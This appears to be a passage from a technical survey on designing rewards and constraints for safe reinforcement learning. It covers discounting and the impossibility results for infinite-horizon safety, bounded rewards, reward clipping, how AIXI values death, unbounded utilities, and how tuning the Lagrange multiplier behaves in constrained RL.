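Both bounds require the designer to know something about the transition probabilities, which describe how likely each next state is after each action. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a designer who knows the states and actions but not these probabilities can still write a reward that works. They study goals written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about whole runs, such as "always avoid obstacles". The best policy is the one most likely to satisfy the goal over an infinite run.

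They prove that no discounted reward can do this for every set of transition probabilities. The result holds for any discount factor below 1, even if the reward depends on the agent's entire history. Their proof uses the goal of eventually reaching a particular state, and they note that the proof is easy to adapt to safety.

Suppose a robot has to choose between two doors. Behind door A it falls at once, and behind door B it is safe forever, so a correct reward must give B the higher return by some margin. Now suppose the robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of staying safe forever behind door A, and a one-in-a-billion chance of falling at each step behind door B. Over an infinite run, it falls with probability 0.999 behind A and probability 1 behind B, so A is safer. But the agent will still choose B, because almost all of a discounted return comes from the early steps, which have hardly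 changed. If these changes are large enough to reverse the agent's choice for a particular reward and discount factor, smaller ones will keep A safer without reversing it.

Few designers would want the robot to choose A, because it would almost certainly fall immediately instead of after a billion steps on average. This proof therefore shows that discounting conflicts with the goal of staying safe forever, and many designers would choose discounting over that goal. The problem in the robot example matters more in practice, because it also arises on missions that end. Once the reward includes deliveries, any fixed penalty is too small for some value of q.

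Using the long-run average reward avoids the conflict with discounting. Alur and colleagues give the agent a reward of 1 for every step before a violation and 0 for every step after it. The expected long-run average then equals the probability of never committing one, whatever the transition probabilities are. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) extends this to every goal in linear temporal logic, and to a wider class of goals, by giving the reward a finite memory. Without that memory, an average reward can't express some goals, such as "visit the petrol station exactly once".

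These average rewards represent only safety, and adding a task brings back the original difficulty. Suppose a robot can take a one-time gamble that raises its average delivery reward from 0.5 to 1 but destroys it with probability p. If its reward is −C per step after it is destroyed, its average reward from gambling is (1 − p) − pC. To deter the gamble, C must exceed 0.5/p − 1, which again grows without limit as p shrinks.

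Other methods keep discounting and adjust a parameter, such as the discount factor. Alur and colleagues review several that preserve the best policy once the parameter is close enough to 1. How close it has to be depends on the transition probabilities, so in practice engineers pick a large default value and hope it is enough.

### Measuring the probabilities first

A designer could try to estimate the transition probabilities and calculate the penalty from them, but a small error can matter a great deal when the goal is to stay safe forever. Alur and colleagues adapt an earlier example in which the policy that is optimal for slightly wrong probabilities has no chance of staying safe under the true ones. The robot has the same problem near q = 0, because the fast route is safe if q is exactly zero but eventually ends in a fall if q is any higher.

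Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, show that no fixed amount of data is enough. They consider two environments in which both actions usually change nothing. With probability p, one action takes the agent to a good state forever and the other takes it to a bad state forever, and the two environments differ only in which action is which. Until the agent has seen one of these rare moves, it can only guess. To choose correctly with probability 1 − δ in both environments, it needs at least

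log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For 95% confidence, that is about 2,300 samples if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no number chosen in advance is always enough. The same paper proves that an agent can learn a temporal-logic goal with this kind of guarantee only if a fixed number of steps settles whether a run has met it. "Never fall" doesn't qualify, but "don't fall in the next 1,000 steps" does.

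Prior knowledge can restore the guarantee. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) gives the smallest nonzero transition probability as an example of what the agent would need to know. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) describes an algorithm that learns each transition probability to within ε/(nT), where n is the number of states, T is a time horizon and ε sets the accuracy of the final policy. With 100 states, a horizon of 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.01, the error is at most one in ten million.

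### What the designer has to know

To rule out all avoidable risk, the designer needs an upper limit on the reward that risk can bring and a lower limit on the discounted risk it adds. The designer chooses the rewards, so the upper limit is easy to find. The lower limit is much harder to find, and safety tests usually provide the wrong kind of evidence. Test runs without a fall can show only that q is probably below some level. A penalty of 450 is enough only if q is at least one in a thousand, which no number of steps without a fall can establish.

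If a perfectly safe policy exists, knowing the smallest nonzero transition probability gives a lower limit on the probability of catastrophe under any unsafe deterministic policy, but the resulting penalty is enormous. With ten states other than the catastrophe, any such policy can reach the catastrophe in at most ten steps. If each step has a probability of at least 0.01, the whole path has a probability of at least 10⁻²⁰. With returns between 0 and 100 and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of about 10²² is sufficient. If every policy carries some risk, this calculation fails because two policies can differ in risk by far less than the smallest transition probability.

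A designer who will tolerate a small extra risk can choose a penalty without knowing the transition probabilities. Let G be the largest possible difference in return between two policies before any penalty. An optimal policy under a penalty of K has a discounted risk at most G/K above the lowest possible, because any further risk would add more expected penalty than the policy could gain in reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, G is at most 100, so a penalty of 100,000 keeps the discounted risk within 0.001 of the minimum.

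This guarantee is compatible with the impossibility theorem because it allows a small excess and discounts late failures. If the robot runs forever, it can still take a route on which it is certain to fall eventually. The penalty can also make the robot more cautious than the designer intended. At K = 100,000, the robot refuses the fast route whenever the route's discounted risk is above about 0.0005, half the risk the designer was willing to accept. This happens because the fast route offers a gain of only 50, while the calculation allowed for 100.

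## Whether a bounded reward can express unbounded harm

The penalties discussed so far were as large as each problem required, up to about 10²² in one case. Designers often can't choose the size so freely, because many learning algorithms and theoretical results assume rewards in a fixed range, usually 0 to 1. Yet some harms seem to have no natural limit. A bounded reward can still represent any harm that is a finite number of times worse than an ordinary loss, but this makes ordinary rewards harder for the agent to tell apart.

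### How much a bounded reward can put at stake

If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, two policies can differ by at most r_max − r_min on any step. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives

largest difference in value = (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

*Accelerated Policy Gradient* (2023) proves this limit for rewards with a lower bound of 0, and *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the version for rewards between −R and R.

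With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return cannot exceed 100. Suppose the delivery robot will earn 1 on every later step if it stays upright and 0 if it falls. A shortcut adds 0.1 to its reward on the present step only, but carries a probability p of a fall. The later rewards from staying upright are worth 100 when they begin one step from now, so they are worth 99 now. The robot therefore takes the shortcut if 99p is less than 0.1, which is when the probability of a fall is below about 1 in 1,000.

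This calculation doesn't depend on who gets hurt. The lowest possible reward is zero per step, so a flat battery that strands the robot permanently and a fall that kills a passer-by can both score zero forever. If they do, the robot will accept the same risk of either outcome.

### Making room for a larger harm

The designer can make the fall worse by moving the ordinary rewards up. Suppose ordinary rewards run from 0 to 1 and the designer would like every step after a catastrophe to score −1,000. To fit these numbers into the range from 0 to 1, add 1,000 to each reward and divide by 1,001:

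new reward = (old reward + 1,000)/1,001

The catastrophe now scores 0 per step, and the ordinary rewards run from about 0.999 to 1. Every policy's value V becomes (V + 100,000)/1,001, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In general, multiplying all utilities by a positive number and adding a constant never changes a preference, a fact about expected utility that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates.

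The limit of 100 still holds, but the shortcut's gain has shrunk from 0.1 to about 0.0001. The robot therefore accepts much less risk for it:

| Catastrophe, per step, before rescaling | Width of the band left for ordinary rewards | Largest risk the robot accepts for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| −1,000 | about 0.001 | about 1 in a million |
| −1,000,000 | about 0.000001 | about 1 in a billion |

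Rescaling loses nothing in exact arithmetic, but a learning agent has only estimates. The fast route without falls was worth 50 more than the slow one. After the second row's rescaling, it is worth only 0.05 more, on a scale that runs to 100. An agent whose neural network gives estimates that are off by 0.1 can still identify a doomed state but can't tell which route delivers more parcels.

Computer arithmetic also limits how large a penalty a bounded reward can express. In the standard 64-bit format, numbers just below 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart. A single penalty of 10²² corresponds to about 10²⁰ per step, which would confine ordinary rewards to a band 10⁻²⁰ wide, and the computer would round them all to exactly 1. If the range runs from −1 to 1, the designer can instead place ordinary rewards near zero, where the format's numbers are much closer together, but the network's own errors remain.

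No rescaling can represent a harm that is worse than every finite multiple of an ordinary loss. As the catastrophe gets worse, the band of ordinary rewards narrows towards a single point. In the limit, the reward is 1 before the catastrophe and 0 after it, so the agent minimises its discounted risk of catastrophe and ignores deliveries, even when two policies are equally safe.

Shakerinava and colleagues formalise such a harm with an axiom called Safety First, which gives absolute priority to avoiding it. This priority violates the continuity axiom that Bowling and colleagues require for a single reward. A pair of numbers, one for safety and one for reward, can represent it, as in Martin Smith's example of the three drugs. Both numbers can be bounded, so the problem with a single reward is that it is only one number, and widening its range wouldn't help.

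They also prove that an agent maximising such pairs always has a best policy that uses no randomness and doesn't depend on where the agent starts, which a constrained MDP may lack. The proof assumes a discount on both numbers, but their model doesn't discount the safety number. The theorem as stated therefore applies only if the designer also discounts safety, which makes late catastrophes count for less.

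### Reward clipping

Some programs keep rewards within a range by clipping them, which replaces every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. Unlike rescaling, clipping can't be reversed, and it changes what the agent prefers. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling on each step of the fast route. A penalty of 1,000 keeps it on the slow route, which is worth 50. With clipping, the step on which it falls scores −1 instead of −999. The fast route is then worth about 91, so the robot prefers it to the slow route and keeps taking it until it falls.

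The best-known program to use clipping is DQN, which DeepMind built to learn many Atari video games with one set of settings. It clips rewards because scores vary so much between games that a learning speed that suits one can prevent learning in another. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of *Ms. Pac-Man*, where a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600. Clipping turns both into 1, so the agent has no reason to hunt ghosts. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that if every non-zero reward is larger than 1, the agent maximises how often it is rewarded instead of how much. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), clipping makes games such as *Bowling* and *Skiing* impossible to solve because the agent cannot tell large rewards from small ones.

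Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with Pop-Art, a method that keeps a running estimate of the average and spread of the values the network is learning, and trains the network on values adjusted to an average of 0 and a spread of 1. Whenever the estimates change, it corrects the network's last layer so that predictions for other situations stay the same. Their agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 of 57 games, and it learned to hunt ghosts. It did worse on some games. In *Time Pilot*, it chased a valuable mothership, while the clipped agent shot at everything that moved, which was safer and scored more in the long run.

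Pop-Art matters more when one agent has to learn all the games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), an agent using it reached a median of 110% of human performance with reward clipping and 101% without it. A comparable agent without Pop-Art reached about 60% with clipping and close to 0% without clipping.

One of van Hasselt and colleagues' experiments resembles learning about a rare catastrophe. A network had to reproduce numbers between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Ordinary training worked best with very small adjustments, because larger ones let the rare example disrupt what the network had learned, but this meant that between rare examples the network hardly improved at reproducing the ordinary numbers. Pop-Art learned much faster. The rare number was only about 64 times the largest ordinary one, far less than the ratio of 1,000 in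 the rescaling example.

Pop-Art rescales values reversibly, so it preserves preferences, but it still reduces the resolution between ordinary values. If one value in a thousand is −1,000 and the rest are near zero, the standard deviation is about 32, and dividing by it shrinks a difference of 1 between ordinary values to about 0.03.

A later remedy has the agent learn compressed values, in which large numbers shrink much more than small ones. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits it to Pohlen and colleagues and describes it as the dominant method for unclipped Atari rewards, used in the record-setting program Agent57. But compression can make an agent underestimate the harm of rare catastrophes. Suppose the compression is a plain square root, and an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million and otherwise loses nothing. The expected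 loss is 1,000. The network instead averages the compressed losses, 1,000 and 0, weighted by probability, and gets 1. Undoing the compression still gives 1, a thousandth of the true expected loss. Practical versions distort less, but a designer who relies on a large penalty has to check how the software changes it.

### An agent for which death is worth zero

Rescaling preserves preferences only if the constant is added to the reward at every step, including steps after the catastrophe. One case where that fails comes from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives each one a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program for it, shifts weight towards the environments that fit its experience, and picks the action with the highest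 weighted average of future reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent does better on average under those weights, though AIXI doesn't do best in every environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly.

Some programs stop producing output partway through, and no general test can identify them all. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it never observes or does anything again. If AIXI gives its two possible next observations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is its chance of dying on that step.

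Martin and colleagues model death as the end of an agent's observations. They prove that this is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with a reward of 0 forever, since a missing observation and a reward of 0 both add nothing to the return. Nobody chose this value of zero, but it determines how death compares with other outcomes. Death is the worst possible outcome if rewards range from 0 to 1, and the best if they range from −1 to 0. They also prove that an agent that knows its environment will avoid an action that is certain to kill it if rewards are non-negative and some alternative is worth more than zero. If rewards are negative, the same agent will take such an action whenever one is available.

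An example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows how the reversal works. On each step, the agent chooses between a cautious action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2. The risky action has a 50% chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. Rewards on successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The table also shows what happens when the designer subtracts 3 from each reward.

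| Rewards for the two actions | Reward per step after death | Always cautious | Always risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| −2 and −1 | 0 | −2 | −0.33 |
| −2 and −1 | −3 | −2 | −2.33 |

In the second row, the agent prefers the risky policy because it soon ends the losses. In the third row, the subtraction also applies after death, so both policies lose 3 compared with the first row and the cautious policy is better by the same margin. If the reward after death stays at zero, adding a constant changes the total more for a long life than for a short one, which changes how attractive living longer is. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is better in either case, because a reward of zero stays zero.

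Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem when the software gives an episode's final state a value of zero. This is why the agent in Nangue Tasse and colleagues' chain, which lost 1 per move, headed straight for the unsafe state. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proposes adjusting this value, lowering it when rewards are positive and raising it when they are negative. In one example, an agent with a final value of zero circles between two states forever, although each lap gives it a net loss. Raising the final value to just above 1 makes it leave. But success and disaster can both end an episode, so they need separate final values. Otherwise, raising the value to make the agent finish would also reward it for crashing.

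Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability means death. They let the designer assign a utility to every possible history, including those that end early, so the designer explicitly chooses the value of death. They also offer another reading, in which the missing probability reflects ignorance about what happens next, and a pessimistic agent assumes the worst continuation that its rewards allow. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is 0 forever, which gives the standard AIXI value.

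In the example the lowest reward is 1, so the pessimistic agent assumes it will get at least 1 per step whatever happens. It values the risky policy at 1.33 and the cautious one at 1. Subtracting 3 from the rewards lowers both values by 3 and doesn't change their ranking, because the assumed worst case also falls by 3. The agent's choice no longer depends on the reward range, but the agent also loses any special aversion to death. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism.

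*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a third way to value missing probability, which counts only the histories in which the agent lives forever. The risky policy is then worth 0, since the agent is certain to die eventually. Caution is worth more than 0 with the original rewards and less than 0 after the subtraction, so the subtraction still reverses which policy is better.

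Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could act as a safety device, since a highly capable agent would find a way to kill itself before it became a threat. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous. The agent's death may also have little to do with what the designer fears. An explosion that kills people but leaves the agent running does not automatically have a value of zero, as the agent's death does, so the designer still has to choose its reward.

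### Why not allow unbounded harm?

A designer might prefer to drop the bound and let the penalty grow with the number of victims. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that an agent like AIXI then can't compare any two policies, because the expected utility of each is minus infinity or undefined. The agent gives an environment whose shortest program has n bits a weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, but the largest number that an n-bit program can produce grows faster than any computable function of n. Across some environments, harm therefore grows faster than probability shrinks, and infinitely many of them each add at least one unit to the expected harm. De Blanc constructs these environments to ignore the agent's actions, so they add the same harm under every policy.

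The earlier paper *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves, in a similar setting, that a computable utility function avoids this problem if and only if it is bounded. De Blanc lists other solutions, such as considering fewer environments, but calls a bounded utility perhaps the simplest. Wyeth and Hutter's general agent already has a bounded utility. To guarantee that a best policy exists, they require that a long enough beginning of any history nearly determine its utility. With finitely many actions and observations per step, only a bounded utility can meet this requirement.

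The difficulty doesn't depend on AIXI's weights. In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a 2022 post, Paul Christiano assumes only a sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. The same argument works for harms. Suppose a lottery gives no harm with probability 1/2, and harms of just over 1, 2, 4 and so on with probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Suppose each outcome is then replaced with a coin toss between no harm and the next harm in the sequence. Every replacement is worse than the outcome it replaces, so the new lottery should be worse than the old one, but the two have exactly the same probabilities, which is a contradiction.

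Several commenters replied that the proof needs a lottery with infinitely many outcomes, and that one can refuse to consider such lotteries or hold that extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. Christiano answered that realistic uncertainty about how many people might ever live seems to be such a lottery. A designer who assigns a finite penalty to one kind of catastrophe doesn't face this problem, because the reward is bounded.

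Even with finitely many outcomes, unbounded harm can let tiny probabilities dominate an agent's decisions. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) describes the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. An agent built on this view would accept the certainty of a serious accident to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough disaster, and its decisions would depend on the probabilities it estimates least well.

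Bounding the reward can also lead an agent to accept far greater harm in exchange for a slightly lower chance of harm. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove that any theory of risky choice must let tiny chances of enormous outcomes override certainties, sometimes let a slight change in probability outweigh any change in scale, or rank options inconsistently. An agent that maximises the expected value of a bounded reward does the second. Suppose the designer scores n deaths as −n/(n + 1,000), which never falls below −1. A million deaths score about −0.999 and a billion about −0.999999. The agent would therefore prefer a 99.8% chance of a billion deaths, with none otherwise, to a million deaths for certain.

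Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of lower bounds, since an additional year of suffering doesn't seem to become less bad because much suffering has already occurred. They add that with a bound, the importance of an act can depend on distant events that it doesn't affect. If the score covers the whole world and is already near its minimum, further harm barely lowers it. In a limited task such as delivering parcels, a designer can largely avoid this by listing the worst outcomes the robot could cause and giving them clearly different scores. Without such a list, the designer has to either score the largest harms almost equally or use an unbounded reward and let very unlikely outcomes dominate the agent's decisions.

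### What a separate constraint changes

A constraint measures the catastrophe with a separate cost, so the reward for deliveries can use the whole range from 0 to 1, and clipping that reward doesn't change the cost. But a constraint doesn't make rare catastrophes easier to learn about. To meet a limit of one in a million, the agent must still estimate a cost that is 0 in almost every run.

A cost of 1 per catastrophe also ignores severity. Under a limit on that cost, an explosion that kills one person counts the same as one that kills a million. The designer can give the second explosion a cost of a million, but then the agent again has to learn small and huge costs on the same scale. Separate limits for each kind of harm avoid this, but the designer has to set a threshold for each.

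A constraint makes harm infinitely bad only if its threshold is zero. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach a target beyond an unsafe region. The agent goes around the region if the threshold is zero or if safety has absolute priority, but cuts through part of it to save distance if the threshold is higher.

Limiting how often the robot may fall also doesn't fix the problem with scoring a fall as zero. Suppose the robot receives a reward of −0.5 at every step and 0 once it has fallen, and the designer limits falls to one run in a hundred. Falling stops the losses, so the best permitted policy is to fall on purpose in one run out of a hundred.

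## Why adjusting a Lagrange multiplier can fail

A designer who sets a constraint still needs an algorithm that finds a good policy within the limit. The most common algorithms weight cost by a Lagrange multiplier λ, which they adjust during training. The policies produced during training often meet this goal on average, but the designer gets only the last one, which can be far from the average.

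### The update rule

Training alternates between two steps. The agent improves its policy at the current price, treating reward minus λ times cost as its reward. The algorithm then measures the new policy's cost and changes the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this update rule for a single constraint. The step size η controls how fast the multiplier changes, and d is the threshold. Taking the larger of zero and the new value keeps the multiplier from going negative.

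In the one-choice example, the risky action earns 1 and fails with probability 0.1, the safe action earns nothing, and the limit is 0.01. The agent prefers to gamble whenever the price is below 10. A round of gambling raises the price by 0.09η, and a round of safety lowers it by 0.01η. Suppose η is 1, the price starts at zero, and the agent finds the best policy at every price (choosing safety if the two actions tie):

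| Round | Price during the round | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 112 | rises from 0 to 9.99 | always gamble |
| 113 to 121 | falls from 10.08 to 10.00 | never gamble |
| 122 | 9.99 | always gamble |
| 123 to 131 | falls from 10.08 to 10.00 | never gamble |

From then on, the agent gambles in one round out of ten. Its long-run average is a 1% risk of failure and a reward of 0.1, as the constrained problem requires. But the policy in each round either always gambles or never does. If training stops after a gambling round, the final agent fails ten times as often as the limit permits, and if it stops after any other round, the agent earns nothing.

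Even the average risk falls slowly toward the limit because of the first 112 rounds. It is still 2% after 1,000 rounds and 1.1% after 10,000.

### Oscillation and lag

Real agents change their policies gradually rather than jumping to the best policy for each value of the multiplier. Under the standard rule for updating the multiplier, they overshoot the policy that gambles one time in ten, even though a gradual learner could stop there.

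Let x be the probability of gambling, and suppose the agent changes x at a speed proportional to how much it would gain, a(1 − 0.1λ). The price changes at speed η(0.1x − 0.01). Combining the two gives

x″ = −0.01·a·η·(x − 0.1)

where x″ is the acceleration of x. This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction, so x swings around 0.1 forever. When x has come back down to 0.1, the price is at its highest, and it keeps pushing x down. By the time the price has returned to 10, x is at its lowest.

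*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports the same pattern in a simulated four-legged robot that had to press buttons while avoiding hazards. The constrained quantity and its multiplier oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind. The paper points out that the standard rule for updating the multiplier is known in control engineering as integral control, which responds only to the accumulated error. Platt and Barr had shown in 1988 that only curvature in the objective and the constraint can damp the oscillations in such a system. In the one-choice example both are linear, so nothing damps the oscillation.

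Averages can hide swings in an agent's behavior. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Progress looked smooth when averaged over several training runs, but in a single run the agent switched between walking normally and lying on the ground. Ding and colleagues raise the same problem with convergence proofs, many of which cover only the average of past performance or a mixture of past policies.

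Some methods give each state its own multiplier, to control risk in every state instead of on average. A neural network sets these multipliers, so a change meant for one state also changes the multipliers of similar states. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this amplifies the oscillations already present in the standard method.

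Stooke and colleagues' remedy is PID control, the method behind many thermostats and cruise controls. It sets the price from three quantities:

λ = max(0, K_P × present excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The excess is the measured cost minus the threshold. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the standard rule. The proportional term, K_P, makes the price react at once and drop as soon as the cost does. In the one-choice example it adds the missing friction:

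x″ = −0.01·a·K_P·x′ − 0.01·a·η·(x − 0.1)

Now x settles at 0.1 and the multiplier at 10. The derivative term, K_D, responds to a cost that is rising but still within the limit.

In Stooke and colleagues' tests on four simulated robot tasks, adding a proportional term reduced the total violation over training for a wide range of values of K_I. On one task, the rule with this term reached combinations of high reward and low violation that the standard rule didn't reach at any step size they tried. On another, adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. Ramirez and colleagues also needed a proportional term for their cosine problem, which no fixed weight solves. With enough damping, their method found the right answer at every limit they tested.

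Adjusting the multiplier works only if the agent learns gradually. An agent that finds the exact best policy for each value of the multiplier will always gamble or never gamble, whatever formula sets that value.

### Starting values and step sizes

To use a Lagrange multiplier, the designer has to choose its initial value and how fast it changes, as well as the constraint threshold, which supporters of constraints argue is easier to choose than a penalty. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation of the widely used OmniSafe software library, warns that the method is sensitive to both the initial value and the rate of change. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if either is too small, it may violate the constraint. In the example code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the multiplier starts at 0.001 and the step size is 0.035, so the agent initially faces almost no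 penalty for unsafe behavior.

When the limit is strict, a multiplier that starts too high takes longer to correct than one that starts too low. In the one-choice example with η = 1, a multiplier that starts at zero takes 112 rounds to pass 10. One that starts at 1,000 takes about 99,000 rounds to fall to 10, and the agent earns no reward in the meantime. The multiplier can fall by at most η × d per round, so an excessive multiplier lasts longer when the permitted risk is smaller.

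Stooke and colleagues varied the step size of the standard rule over several orders of magnitude on another four-legged robot task. Larger steps made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the agent also earned less reward. On the button task, they attributed the lower reward to the multiplier, which kept jumping between its extremes and left the agent little chance to learn steadily.

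The right settings also depend on the scale of the reward. If the designer makes every reward ten times larger, the multiplier has to rise tenfold, as a penalty would. Its starting value and step size must also grow tenfold, or training will behave as if the designer had divided them by ten. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. Training then looked nearly identical when they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10.

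Ramirez and colleagues accept that the step size needs tuning but consider this a milder problem than choosing a penalty, because a wrong penalty changes the problem being solved, while a wrong step size affects only how well the program solves the intended one. In their classification experiment, the adjusted weight reached the 70% target for step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude. That experiment involved no exploration and no rare events, so the cost was easy to measure at every step.

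Adjusting the multiplier sometimes leaves another value to tune. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the multiplier change from episode to episode but needs an upper bound on it. To find the bound, the paper tests eight fixed multipliers between 0.3 and 1,000. It picks the largest one for which the agent keeps at least 75% of its unpenalised return at that value and at every smaller value tested.

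### When the threshold is zero

A designer who wants no catastrophes will set the threshold to zero. The measured violation is then never below zero, so the Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) described this problem for a single agent, and Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, found it in teams of robots too.

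A rising multiplier does no harm if the agent can avoid failure entirely. In the one-choice example with a threshold of zero, the multiplier rises to just above 10 and the agent stops gambling. The multiplier then stays constant, and the final policy is the correct one.

Learning agents rarely eliminate failures completely, because they keep exploring. Suppose the agent gambles 1% of the time, however large the multiplier is. The cost is then 0.001 in every round, and with η = 1 the multiplier passes 1,000 after about a million rounds. A multiplier that large magnifies the effect of every accident on the policy, so one bad batch can undo much of what the agent has learned.

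Stooke and colleagues limit the size of each update by dividing the combined objective by 1 + λ. But when λ is 1,000, the reward's weight is only about 0.1%, so the agent almost stops learning its task.

To fix this, both papers on zero thresholds use the epigraph form, which has no multiplier. The designer's program picks a target z for the total task cost, a measure of how badly the task goes. The agent then learns to minimise the larger of its worst safety violation and the amount by which its task cost exceeds z. An outer search finds the smallest z that the agent can meet without a violation. Since z is added to the objective instead of multiplying part of it, a large z doesn't make the updates larger.

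Zhang, So and colleagues tested this method on eight tasks in two simulators, with the same settings throughout. It was as safe as their most cautious comparison method and performed the tasks as well as their least cautious one. On small quadcopters, it completed two joint tasks every time without a safety failure. The method assumes deterministic motion and a function that measures how close each robot is to danger, such as its distance to an obstacle. A catastrophe that gives no warning provides no such measure.

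The multiplier can also keep growing when the threshold is above zero. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained video game characters under several constraints at once. If the agent took a long time to discover how to meet one of them, that constraint's multiplier became very large and destabilised training. They therefore normalised the multipliers and the weight on the main task so that together they always add up to 1. This keeps updates small, but the main task gets almost no weight while the agent is still looking for a policy that meets the constraints. To prevent that, they added a constraint requiring a minimum level of success at the task.

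### When catastrophes are rare

A small threshold above zero causes a different problem, since most measurements include no catastrophes. Suppose the limit is one catastrophe per million runs, and the algorithm measures the catastrophe rate over batches of 1,000 runs. A batch without a catastrophe lowers the multiplier by 0.000001η, while a batch with one raises it by about 0.001η.

Now take a policy that is ten times riskier than the limit. About 99% of its batches contain no catastrophe, so the price falls after almost every batch. The occasional jumps more than make up for this on average, because the measured cost is correct on average. But they come so rarely that no step size works well:

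| Step size η | Catastrophes needed to raise the price from 0 to 10 | Batches without a catastrophe needed to bring it back to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 10,000 | 10 million |
| 100 | at least 100 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

If each update changes the multiplier only slightly, the agent has to cause thousands of catastrophes before the multiplier has much effect, which is feasible only in a simulator. Larger updates make the agent very cautious after one catastrophe and reckless again after a long period without one.

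The usual benchmarks can't show how serious this problem is. They mostly count frequent contacts with hazards, and commonly allow 25 units of cost per episode. *CRAX* (2026), a recent benchmark, calls a policy safe if its average cost over 128 episodes is below 25. A catastrophe with a probability of one in a thousand per episode wouldn't occur in 88% of such tests. So the published successes of multiplier methods are mainly evidence about how they handle repeated small harms.

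The Mars rover experiment in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) is closer to a catastrophe. The rover crosses a grid to reach a goal, the shorter route passes more rocks, and hitting a rock ends the episode. The paper's method learned faster and more steadily than the standard one, but the limits on the probability of hitting a rock were 1% and 50%, and collisions at those rates are frequent enough to measure in a few hundred runs.

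### Errors in the estimated cost

The agent usually learns which actions are dangerous from a cost critic, a neural network that predicts future cost. The effect of an error in the critic depends on whether the algorithm also uses the critic to set the Lagrange multiplier.

Suppose the critic in the one-choice example predicts half the true risk. If the algorithm adjusts the multiplier using measured catastrophes, the multiplier settles at about 20 instead of 10, and the agent gambles as often as it should. If the algorithm uses the critic's prediction, it stops raising the multiplier once the predicted risk is 1%, when the true risk is 2%.

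Tessler and colleagues train the critic on discounted costs, which are easier to predict, but adjust the multiplier using the original constraint, measured over complete runs. They prove that training converges to a policy that satisfies the original constraint if every policy at which the discounted cost stops improving also satisfies it. This condition can fail when catastrophes happen late in a run, because discounting shrinks their cost.

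If a single critic predicts reward minus λ times cost, its predictions become out of date whenever the multiplier λ changes. Stooke and colleagues instead use separate critics for reward and cost, because λ can change quickly in their method.

The problem is harder when nobody records which action caused the harm. *TraCeS* (2025) learns which actions are responsible from labels that mark a whole run, or the first part of one, only as accepted or rejected. According to the paper, the agent can behave unsafely early in training, before its estimates settle.

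### Getting a usable final policy

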